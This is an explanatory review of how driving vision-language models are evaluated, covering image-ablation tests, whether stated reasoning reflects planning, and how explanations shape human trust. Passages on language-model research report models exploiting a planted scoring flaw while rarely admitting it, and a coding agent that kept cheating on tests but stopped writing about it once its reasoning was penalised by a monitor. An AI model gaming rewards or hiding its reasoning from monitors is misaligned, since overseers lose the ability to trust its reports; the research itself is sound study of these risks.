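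The weather results are harder to interpret. Gangisetty and colleagues treat a low rate of changed answers as a sign that a model is not using the image, which is plausible for Moondream's 13.4 percent. But the rate includes every change, whether or not it is correct. Fog should change the answer about headlights, for example, but not the answer about whether the road has a junction. PaliGemma changed its answers most often and still got a third of the questions wrong.

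Without the image, some models refused to answer and others confidently recommended an action. When Gangisetty and colleagues asked for explanations, those given for wrong answers often cited general safety advice or hazards that were not in the scene, such as a wet road. They chose these cases because the models had failed on them, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

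### Newer models

The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models do well on visual questions, but a high score with the image present does not show how many answers a model could have guessed without it.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced 960 questions from ten general visual benchmarks to two answer options each. People who read the question first and then viewed the image for as long as they liked got 81.0 percent right. Six of the 20 models did better, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. Random guessing would score 50 percent, but a model could beat that without using the image by picking up hints in the wording.

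Careful question-writing can remove some of those hints. For *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) wrote 5,053 questions about traffic rules in six countries. A model has to identify the country from clues such as road signs and number plates. They worded the questions so that the text alone would not give away the answer, and included wrong options that could be right in another country. They attribute most of the open models' errors to gaps in knowledge of local rules, and fewer to misreading the image, so a wrong answer need not mean that a model did not use the image.

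Allowing a model to abstain also makes a large difference. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Gemma-4-12B could abstain on driving questions. It did so on 2,884 of 2,991 questions when given the text without the images. A car could use an abstention, unlike a confident guess, as a signal to slow down or hand over control.

None of these studies repeats the driving comparison on the strongest models of late 2026. Gemma's abstentions and Qwen2-VL-72B's sharp fall on DriveBench are evidence against a general claim that VLMs ignore images, but they don't show whether a particular model relies on the image for a particular driving decision.

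### Right diagnoses with wrong descriptions

In an early example from medicine, Qiao Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. It chose the right diagnosis about as often as physicians did, but more than a third of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation, which a doctor checking only the diagnoses would have missed. The most common flaw was a wrong description of the image.

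Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average, and their explanations often described details of images they had not been given. The researchers also trained a text-only language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average.

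The figure of 70 to 80 percent somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 75 percent with images and 50 percent without them keeps two thirds of its accuracy by guessing alone. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 percent with images and about 44 percent without, so it kept 71 percent of its accuracy but 57 percent of its advantage over guessing. The model could still answer many questions from their wording, and the X-ray result does not depend on this calculation.

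Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. A test that announces the missing image, or invites the model to abstain, may therefore underestimate how much a model can get from the wording. Gemma's abstentions show that it can decline to answer, but it may still have been able to guess.

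### Planning without cameras

A model that answers quiz questions well by guessing might still need camera images to drive. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* with models that plan a path. To build a dataset called DriveMind, they took about 50,000 moments from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded human driving, and used GPT-4.1 to explain what the driver did next in each. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter VLM, several times, leaving out different material each time.

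The full version received images from eight cameras and text giving the car's speed, its movements over the last three seconds and the next point on its route. It generated an explanation and then a path for the next three seconds. The team tested each version on 14 types of scenario, with 200 examples of each. In the closed-loop test, a scenario scores zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Otherwise, the score combines measures such as speeding, comfort and time to collision. The table shows the results at three seconds.

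| What the model had in training and testing | Closed-loop score | Collisions | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, speed, history and route | 92.4 | 2.2% | 0.33 m |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 2.6% | 0.33 m |
| Speed, history and route only | 92.5 | 2.5% | 0.32 m |
| Images and reasoning, with speed and route but no history | 87.9 | 5.1% | 0.78 m |
| Images and reasoning, with route only | 81.3 | 5.3% | 2.04 m |
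| Images and reasoning only | 79.2 | 6.6% | 2.26 m |

A model without camera images or reasoning drove as well as the full version. It collided in about eight more scenarios out of 2,800, a difference chance could easily produce. Another VLM, LLaVA-1.6, showed a similar result, scoring 91.3 with images and reasoning and 92.9 without them. Song and colleagues conclude that these models plan from the text about the car's motion and route, and that the reasoning is a by-product.

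A car without cameras can avoid nearly every collision because the text its model receives describes the movements of a human driver who could see. If that driver had begun to brake for a pedestrian, the falling speed is in the history, and a model that continues the braking will usually stop in time. Three seconds is also short enough that most cars can carry on roughly as before. The model is at risk of a collision when something happens that the human had not yet reacted to, but such scenes have little effect on an average.

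The comparison proves that a score of 92 on this test is no evidence that a model can see the road. It does not prove that the full model ignores its images, because Song and colleagues trained the version without images separately, and that version had to learn to manage without them.

The drop to 79.2 is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than it first appears. The images capture a single moment, so they don't show how fast the car is going, and no camera can show where the passenger wants to go. A good driver would need to know both. Without a version that lacks both the images and the text, it is unclear how much the images contributed to the 79.2.

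Song and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several plans for each scene and training favours the better ones. They hoped that rewarding good plans would teach the model to reach them by reasoning. The full model's score fell from 92.4 to 91.7. They also trained the original Qwen2.5-VL this way without first showing it examples. It scored 84.5 with the text about motion and route, and 55.4 when they withheld that text during both training and testing.

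The paper describes the version without the text as falling well below the untrained model. That version did worse on open-loop score (27.8 against 31.5) and collision rate (20.4 percent against 9.9 percent), but its closed-loop score was better (55.4 against 37.0). The training also did little to make the models use their explanations. It rewarded positions and speeds close to the human driver's and the correct output format, and a model could earn all of these rewards while ignoring its own reasoning.

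### A false reading of the car's motion

Comparing separately trained models cannot show which inputs a finished model uses, so Song and colleagues also changed the inputs to finished models. They altered the text to give the car a sideways speed of one tenth its forward speed, and left the images unchanged. A planner that checked the text against the images of the road should stay in its lane. They treated a shift of more than about half a lane at the end of the planned path as a sign that the model was relying on the text.

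The full model after reinforcement learning shifted by 8.71 metres on average. OmniDrive, which they had retrained on the same data, shifted by 7.58 metres. These figures need a comparison. The simplest possible planner would just carry the stated motion forward. If the car's forward speed is *v*, the added sideways speed is 0.1*v*, and after three seconds the car has moved sideways by

0.1*v* × 3 = 0.3*v*.

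At 10 metres a second, this is 3 metres, most of the width of a lane. Reaching 8.71 metres would require an average speed of 29 metres a second, or about 105 km/h, which is implausible for a dataset of city driving. So either the models reacted far more strongly than simple extrapolation would, or the change to the text was larger than the paper describes.

The published examples do not settle this. In one, a car is moving at about 9 metres a second, and the altered plan moves it more than 6 metres sideways within the first fifth of a second, which no car can do. In another, the car is stationary at a red light. The stated formula would change nothing, because a tenth of zero is zero, yet the plans shift about 3 metres sideways. The models were clearly sensitive to the text, but the size of the shift does not reliably measure how sensitive they were.

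Mirroring the car's history gave a clearer result. If the car had drifted to its current position from the left, the altered text said it had drifted in from the right, while the current speed and the images stayed the same. Both models reversed the direction of their plans in every case. In one example, the stated reasoning still described a left-hand curve and recommended steering left, but the path went right. The input was unusual because the mirrored history could conflict with the car's current motion, but the images still showed which way the road went.

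This is good evidence that, in these two models, the recent path could override the cameras. Song and colleagues' attention measurements also support this, though researchers dispute how much attention weights reveal. Song and colleagues did not edit the explanation to see whether the planned path changed, which would test the link between the two more directly.

### Naming the camera that shows the evidence

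Evaluators can also ask a model where it found its answer. In *Where Does the Answer Come From?*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote 122 questions about possible conflicts between road users, each with images from six cameras around a car. For nearly every question, annotators identified the one camera with the clearest evidence. For example, if a van is approaching from behind on the left, the model should name the rear-left camera.

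Claude named the correct camera 82.6 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 77.5 percent and Gemini 74.1 percent. The published breakdown implies that the front camera was correct for 88 of the 122 questions, so always naming it would score 72 percent. When the evidence was in a side camera, Claude found it 46 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 54 percent and Gemini 58 percent.

The paper reports that 192 of 732 trials combined a wrong camera with a right answer, but the camera choice and the answer come from different runs. The model chose a camera from all six images in one run, then answered the question in a separate run where the researchers had given it the right image. A correct answer in that second run is unsurprising and does not show that the model reached it from the wrong evidence. Nearly half of the 192 cases also come from one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

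A shared task based on the same benchmark gives a better estimate because models had to give the answer and the camera together. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks*, report that GPT-5.6 got 91.5 percent of the answers right, 74.6 percent of the cameras and 71.2 percent of both. It therefore answered 54 of the 59 questions correctly but named the wrong camera for 12 of those 54. The organisers' baseline scored higher on cameras, at 78.0 percent, but its average across the six camera positions was 16.7 percent, or one in six, which is what a program would score if it always named the same camera.

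Even the 12 mismatches have two possible explanations. GPT-5.6 may have guessed the answer without using the relevant image, or it may have used the right image and then named the wrong camera, which would be a fault in its report and not in its answer. Evaluators cannot tell which happened by asking the model. They would have to black out one camera at a time and see which one changes the answer.

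### Whether better tests are enough

Defenders of outcome testing can accept almost all of these results and draw a different lesson. An evaluator can remove an image, add fog or mirror the car's history without inspecting the model's internals or believing its explanations. These are still outcome tests, because the evaluator only changes the input and counts mistakes. On this view, the earlier tests failed because they were too easy, and the remedy is to write harder ones.

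*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) recounts that planners scored almost as well on nuScenes, a popular open-loop benchmark, when researchers blanked their cameras. The field responded with new simulation-based tests, including Bench2Drive and NAVSIM. On NAVSIM, current driving VLAs do score lower when their images get worse. AutoVLA's score fell from 89.5 to 80.4 when Fu and colleagues halved the brightness, and to 84.2 when they blurred the images.

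Benchmark designers can check whether models need the image to answer a question. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which six open models scored below 10 percent without images, so the wording reveals very little about the answers. Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning up existing benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. When they did this with three models, about three quarters of the questions disappeared. Lucky guesses explain much of that loss. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent, of the questions. The filter therefore removes many questions that do need the image, but those that remain are a fairer test of vision for these models.

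Outcome tests can also lead to a repair without anyone needing to know why a model is fragile. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on a mixture of clear, blurred and darkened images. Its average loss under blur and darkness shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, with no loss on clear images.

The same experiment shows the limit of this approach. The training also helped with motion blur, which is similar to the blur in the training images, but it hardly helped with the other new kinds of damage, such as heavy compression. Scores on clear images also did not reliably predict which models would cope best with snow. In 17 of 55 pairs, the model that did better on clear images did worse in snow. Evaluators therefore had to anticipate each condition and test it separately.

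Testers cannot try every combination of cues that might affect a decision. With 20 cues, each present or absent, a single scene has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million. Changing one cue at a time needs only 20 tests, but it can miss a model that relies on two cues together. Song and colleagues chose to alter the car's history because they already suspected that models relied on it.

Removing the whole image would also not catch the copying model from the 500 crosswalk scenes. That model relies on the braking cars in the picture, so without the image it would fail just as badly as the model that detects pedestrians, and it would pass as a model that uses its cameras. To expose it, testers have to edit out the other cars and leave the pedestrian, so they must already suspect that the model relies on those cars. They could check the model's stated reason, but a model that brakes because of the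 other cars may still write that it is braking for the pedestrian.

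## The case against relying on explanations

Sceptics of process measures accept that a car can stop for the wrong reason, but they doubt that stated reasoning or an attention map will reveal this. They also worry that people who see these explanations will trust the car more than its driving justifies.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general position that experts should certify how well a system performs instead of trying to explain its decisions afterwards. The paper has nearly fifty authors from universities and technology companies. It separates trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which is practical dependence on performance that people can check. Someone can rely on a system in this sense without understanding it.

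Their criticism covers explanations added to an opaque system after the fact, often using a second, simpler model. They accept that such tools help engineers debug. A driving VLA's stated reason could help produce the path, but if it doesn't, it is no better than an explanation added afterwards.

### Reasoning that omits the cause

Evaluators usually grade a driving model's stated reasoning as a proxy for how often the car will crash. The grade is useful for this if the reasoning reflects how the model chose its path, and if models that choose in the approved way crash less often. Using attention maps as a proxy depends on the same two assumptions. Nobody has shown that driving models that score better on either measure crash less on public roads, and the evidence so far comes from recorded and simulated drives.

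Research on language models gives good reason to doubt that a model's explanation reflects how it made its choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one option. The hint was sometimes a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option and sometimes an answer buried in metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

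The team also tested whether training that rewards correct answers makes reasoning more faithful. The rate of faithful reasoning rose at first, then levelled off at 28 percent on a broad set of exam questions and 20 percent on a harder set of science questions. In a separate experiment, the team planted a flaw in the scoring so that a model could earn rewards by picking a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to do this on more than 99 percent of questions, but in five of the six set-ups they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

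In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought presented it as a way to interpret a model. They argue that this is a mistake, partly because a transformer computes along many parallel paths but writes one token at a time, so its text can describe only part of the computation. They still consider chain of thought useful, but want causal tests before anyone treats it as an explanation.

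In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether film A came out before film B and whether B came out before A, and counted the pairs for which a model systematically gave the same answer to both and justified each one. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test is much narrower, because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it, but it shows that the 25 percent figure is not a general rate of honesty.

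METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected that most of Chen and colleagues' hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require written working, the models' reasoning almost always revealed that they had used the hints. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguished text a model needs for its computation from text that merely rationalises an answer. They found that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing when they need the text.

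This reply is weaker for driving than for mathematics, because braking for a pedestrian requires no written reasoning. AutoVLA can plan without reasoning, and Song and colleagues' planner scored as well without it as with it. In *GridDriver* (2026), removing the explanation shortened three-second plans by an average of only 0.10 metres. Ordinary driving decisions therefore look more like the simple hints than the complicated ones. A construction site with contradictory signs might require several written steps, and the reasoning there could be more informative.

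### Warnings and reassurance

Advocates of process evaluation reply that a signal can be useful even if it misses most faults. For example, in 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to monitor a coding agent for cheating on its tests. The monitor caught 60 percent of the cheating when it could see only the agent's actions and 95 percent when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

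A made-up driving example shows how much a weaker signal could add. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's plans are dangerous, and that its reasoning contains a visible fault, such as a pedestrian who isn't there, in 30 percent of dangerous plans and 2 percent of safe ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(dangerous | fault) = (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.13.

A plan whose reasoning has a visible fault is 13 times as likely to be dangerous as the average plan, so engineers who review such plans will find problems much faster than by choosing plans at random. But if the reasoning has no visible fault, the probability of danger falls only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, so finding no fault is almost no evidence that the plan is safe.

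Chen and colleagues' results have the same asymmetry. An evaluator learns something when a model writes that it used a hint, but very little when the model doesn't mention the hint. The sceptics' objection is therefore much stronger against a carmaker that offers explanations with no apparent faults as proof of safety than against an engineer who searches the explanations for faults.

### Safe driving by unfamiliar means

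Sceptics also question the standard that graders apply. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human expert would choose one time in ten thousand. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A driving system might likewise make good decisions based on evidence that people don't notice.

Suppose a model slows because it detects a moving shadow under a parked van, and in its training data such shadows often appeared just before a pedestrian. NVIDIA's annotators might not list the shadow among the relevant objects. A grader who compared the model's reason with theirs would then mark a correct reason as wrong. If developers trained the model to match the annotators, it might stop using the shadow, or keep using it but give a different reason.

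People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. A model that learned to explain itself as people do could also leave out what influenced its answers.

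Image classifiers use patterns that people can't see, as Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2019. They made tiny changes to photographs so that an existing network put each one in a randomly chosen category, then labelled the photographs with those categories. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. A new network trained only on these photographs still classified 63 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information.

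The same experiment supports process evaluation, because an attacker can also use these patterns to change a network's answer without visibly changing the picture. A cue that is informative on test data can still be dangerous to depend on. The shadow under the van, for example, might be an excellent cue at noon but useless at night.

Advocates of process evaluation can require a model to rely on cues that are present and mean the same thing wherever the car drives, without requiring it to reason like a human. To test whether a model relies on a shadow to detect a pedestrian, an evaluator could edit out only the shadow and check whether the car still slows.

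### Trust that follows the explanation

Developers sometimes treat a persuasive explanation as an achievement in itself. In the user study for *UniDrive* (2026), a system that describes risks in driving scenes, 25 licensed drivers compared its explanations with those of another model. They judged which explanation was more useful, which was more accurate, and which AI they would trust more in their own car. The paper presents their preference for UniDrive as a step towards trust in safety-critical systems, but the explanations did not show them how safely a car would drive with either system.

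Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how much explanations affect people's opinion of the driving. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as braking for a pedestrian or merging onto a busy highway. The car announced what it was doing and why, in speech and on its dashboard. Each participant saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but different explanations. The car gave the right action and reason in one version, the right action but the wrong reason in another (such as a cyclist when it was braking for a pedestrian), and the wrong action and reason in the third.

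| Average response | Both right | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking over | 37% | 24% | 16% |

In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, participants' confidence in the driving fell by almost half when the explanations were wrong, even though the driving never changed. The fall was larger when the announced action would have caused an accident. This is strong evidence that people judge driving partly by the explanation, but weaker evidence for the sceptics' main worry, undeserved trust. The study had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether good explanations raised confidence above the level the driving alone would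 have produced. Participants could also see that the explanations were wrong, whereas undeserved trust is most likely when a false reason fits the scene.

The drop in confidence may have been sensible. If a real car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, it might predict the person's movements badly next time. In the experiment, a wrong explanation was not evidence of this risk, because the researchers had written the explanations separately from the driving. In a real car, it would be evidence only if the explanation came from the same perception that guided the path.

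Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, found that vague wording in a car's explanations can hide misidentifications. They gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the explanations used vague terms, such as "road users" for pedestrians and "vehicle" for everything from a bicycle to a car. The explanations on the other two rides were specific. On one of these rides, 1 of 22 explanations contained a misidentification, and on the other, 12 of 24 did. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

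On a seven-point scale, passengers rated how safe they felt at 4.89 with vague explanations, 4.93 with specific ones that were nearly always right, and 3.86 with specific ones that were wrong half the time. Their average anxiety was 2.81, 2.79 and 3.93, respectively. The vague explanations could not reveal a perception error, yet passengers felt about as safe with them as with the accurate specific ones. A company whose perception system made many mistakes could calm its passengers by making the explanations vaguer, without fixing the system.

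People's behavior can differ from how they say they feel. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 drivers in a simulated car that sometimes asked them to take over. A small robot on board gave half of them only accurate information, while a third of the information it gave the others was wrong. On the first drive, the robot gave its reasons unprompted, and drivers complied equally often whether it was accurate or not. On the second, it gave reasons only when asked, and drivers with the accurate robot complied more often.

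This could mean that volunteered reasons hide unreliability, but the study doesn't establish it. Drivers refused only 9 of about 240 requests, so a few refusals could produce or hide a difference. The drive with volunteered reasons also always came first, when drivers had the least experience of the robot's mistakes. On both drives, drivers with the accurate robot took over faster, so their behaviour partly depended on its reliability.

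Explanations can also improve how people drive. *Information vs situation* describes an earlier simulator experiment with a car that braked automatically. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead. But they drove most safely when the car announced both the action and the reason, even though those messages caused more negative feelings.

Advocates of process evaluation conclude that explanations should expose doubt and error. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research in which communicating a car's uncertainty helped people judge its abilities more accurately. But frequent errors may not produce the right amount of caution. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, found that when a display on the outside of a car malfunctioned, people started to ignore it, which made the effects of overtrust worse.

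Engineers can also use explanations better than passengers can. They can compare thousands of explanations with sensor recordings, while a passenger has a few seconds to assess one and is usually doing something else. Evidence that explanations mislead passengers is therefore a reason to be careful about showing them in the car, but a much weaker reason for engineers not to study them.

### A planner that has to use its explanation

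Motional, a robotaxi company, and researchers at MIT tried to build a self-driving car that gives trustworthy explanations. Eoin Kenny and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their system, CW-Net, goes inside an existing neural planner, which is not a VLM. It converts the planner's internal information into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the last stage of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. The concepts shown on the dashboard therefore affect the car's decision.

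*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The display's explanation was faithful but ungrounded, and it was useful because it revealed the planner's error.

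In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist. A backup braking system stopped the car, so an evaluator who only counted collisions would have recorded a success. The safety driver became more cautious after seeing the display.

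In online studies, explanations also helped people predict what the car would do. One study included nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another analysed responses from 99 people and compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. These results are better evidence against the sceptics' view than a survey about trust would be, because predictions can be checked against what the car does. They do not show that the display prevents crashes. Safety drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, which could be a problem in an emergency.

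Sceptics can reply that a better outcome test would have found the cyclist fault too. Testers could have switched off the backup brakes in simulation, or counted how often the brakes intervened. The concept scores are also an incomplete account of the planner, because a score labelled "close to cyclist" can carry other information that helps the planner but isn't shown by the label. Still, the display prompted caution before anyone had thought to run those tests. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with explanations in ordinary language, which he says may be understandable without being accurate. CW-Net therefore gives some support to inspecting the process, but little to trusting free-form sentences from a VLA.

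### Measures that become targets

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Process measures are vulnerable to this because a model can often improve its score without gaining the property the score is supposed to measure. If graders penalise explanations that name the wrong object, a model can avoid the penalty by not naming objects. Omeiza and colleagues' vague explanations contained no visible errors because they left out such details.

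Simply picking the model with the best score causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose an explanation's grade *g* is the sum of its faithfulness *f* and its polish *p*, which vary independently among candidate models and follow normal distributions. If a model's grade is *g* points above average, its expected faithfulness is above average by

*g* × Var(*f*) / (Var(*f*) + Var(*p*)).

If polish has three times the variance of faithfulness, a model whose explanations are graded four points above average is on average only one point more faithful. Training a model on the grade can be worse than using the grade to choose between models, because if polish is easier to learn, nearly all of the improvement may come from polish. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, strongly penalising suspicious reasoning taught a model to keep cheating without writing about it. NVIDIA already rewards agreement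 between a model's explanation and its driving path when it trains Alpamayo models, and a model could earn that reward by describing whatever path it was going to take anyway.

Developers optimize for outcome measures too, and a planner could score well on nuScenes with its cameras blanked. A low crash count on real roads is much harder to achieve without safe driving, but crashes can be counted only after the harm has occurred.

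Process advocates can also protect their measures by keeping some of them out of training. Polished writing can raise an explanation's grade, but it doesn't help a model pass an intervention, which tests whether changing a sentence in the explanation changes the path. A developer who trained on a fixed set of replacement sentences could still teach a model to respond only to those, so evaluators would have to keep inventing new ones.

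### Reasoning without text

Some newer models don't write out their reasoning. A language model normally condenses its internal state into one token before taking the next step. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state is a vector of thousands of numbers. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a language model called Coconut to feed this vector back in as its next input. In 2025 Shuhan Tan and colleagues proposed LCDrive, a driving model that reasons in internal representations instead of sentences.

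Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, explain why reasoning without text appeals to people who build robots. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many movements and doesn't specify the one the robot needs now. Their robot model instead produces a small set of vectors, which it uses while generating a whole sequence of movements and never turns into text.

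Wu and colleagues also wanted to check that the vectors were useful, so during training a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, has to predict the right movements from the same vectors. On a simulated test that moves objects and changes tasks, the model succeeded 64.0 percent of the time on average, against 58.0 percent for π0.5, a leading robot model. When the test moved the objects, the success rate rose from 26.8 to 39.3 percent. The paper calls such reasoning verifiable, meaning that another copy of the model can act on it, but a person still can't read it.

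When a model reasons in vectors instead of text, evaluators lose the easiest process measures, such as checking whether the reasoning sounds plausible or mentions a pedestrian who isn't there. Sceptics argue that safety approval therefore shouldn't depend on written reasons, since such rules could become useless or discourage developers from using a better-performing design. Process advocates can answer that readable reasoning is worth some loss of performance. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research institutes, urged developers to consider what monitoring they would lose before adopting models that reason without text.

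Some process tests still work when a model's reasoning is hidden in vectors. Researchers can train a classifier to detect concepts in the vectors, as CW-Net does with its planner, though the classifier may find information that the model never uses. They can also take the vectors from a scene with a clear road, insert them while the model processes a scene with a pedestrian, and see whether the path changes. A change would be harder to interpret than one that followed an edit to a written sentence, because it is hard to tell what else differs between the two sets of vectors.

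## Does the stated reasoning change what the car does?

An experimenter can edit a sentence in a model's written reasoning and know exactly what changed. Two studies from 2026 did this, keeping the images and motion history the same and checking whether the planned path changed. Song and colleagues did not edit their models' explanations.

### Rewriting one sentence

Manalu and colleagues applied this test to four driving VLAs. For a given scene, let *a*(self) be the path a model plans from its own reasoning, and *a*(*T*) the path it plans after an edit *T* to that reasoning. The raw effect of the edit is the distance between the two paths,

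*d*(*T*) = *D*(*a*(*T*), *a*(self)),

where *D* is the average or final displacement error. Some of this distance may have nothing to do with meaning, because any new wording gives the network different tokens to process. They therefore had a language model paraphrase the original reasoning, measured how far the paraphrase moved the path, and subtracted that distance:

Δ(*T*) = *d*(*T*) − *d*(paraphrase).

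One of their edits changed "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" to say that the path was clear and the car should keep its current speed. In the earlier crosswalk example, the car was travelling at 10 metres a second and planned to stop after 25 metres. If the new plan followed the edited text completely, its path would be an average of 13.8 metres from the original. If a paraphrase moved the path by 0.2 metres, subtracting that would leave 13.6 metres as the effect of the changed meaning. If the edited text also moved the path by only 0.2 metres, the effect would be zero, because changing the meaning would have moved the path no more than changing the wording.

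Manalu and colleagues changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a sentence from another scene. They also removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with full stops and line breaks of the same length. For comparison, they blanked each model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. The scenes came from two collections of recorded driving, DriveLM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table gives the path's average displacement in metres, with the paraphrase effect subtracted for the text edits.

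| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler text | Sentence from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
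| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that reacted strongly to all three changes of meaning, but its largest reaction was only 19.5 percent of its reaction to blanked cameras. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to a changed decision. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-R1 reacted to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to negated ones, so its path did not depend consistently on meaning.

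Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning changed its planned path almost exactly as much as paraphrasing it did. The model could apparently plan nearly the same path from the images and motion history alone. The reasoning seems to affect the path mainly when it conflicts with those inputs, which is unusual in normal operation because the model writes the reasoning from them.

The results for AutoVLA and ORION are harder to interpret because the edits that changed the decision replaced only part of the text, and the rest could still support the original decision. These edits replaced the whole sentence in the Alpamayo models, but only the block that explains the action in AutoVLA and only the justification after the recommended action in ORION. Deleting the text also gives a model an input unlike its training examples, so the path may move because the format is unfamiliar, not because the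 model was using the reasoning.

These averages also leave out the direction of the change. If the text changes from "stop" to "go" and the path moves by half a metre, the car might be going farther, stopping sooner or drifting sideways. An average of 0.64 metres could come from small changes in every scene or large changes in a few.

### Erasing the object that the model names

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the stated reason depends on the scene. They chose scenes in which a model's reasoning named one removable object, such as a stopped truck. They used image-editing software to erase the object, along with its shadows and reflections, from every camera frame, then had the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

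The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present. This is good evidence of grounding, because reasoning based only on which objects are common in such scenes would still have included some of the erased objects.

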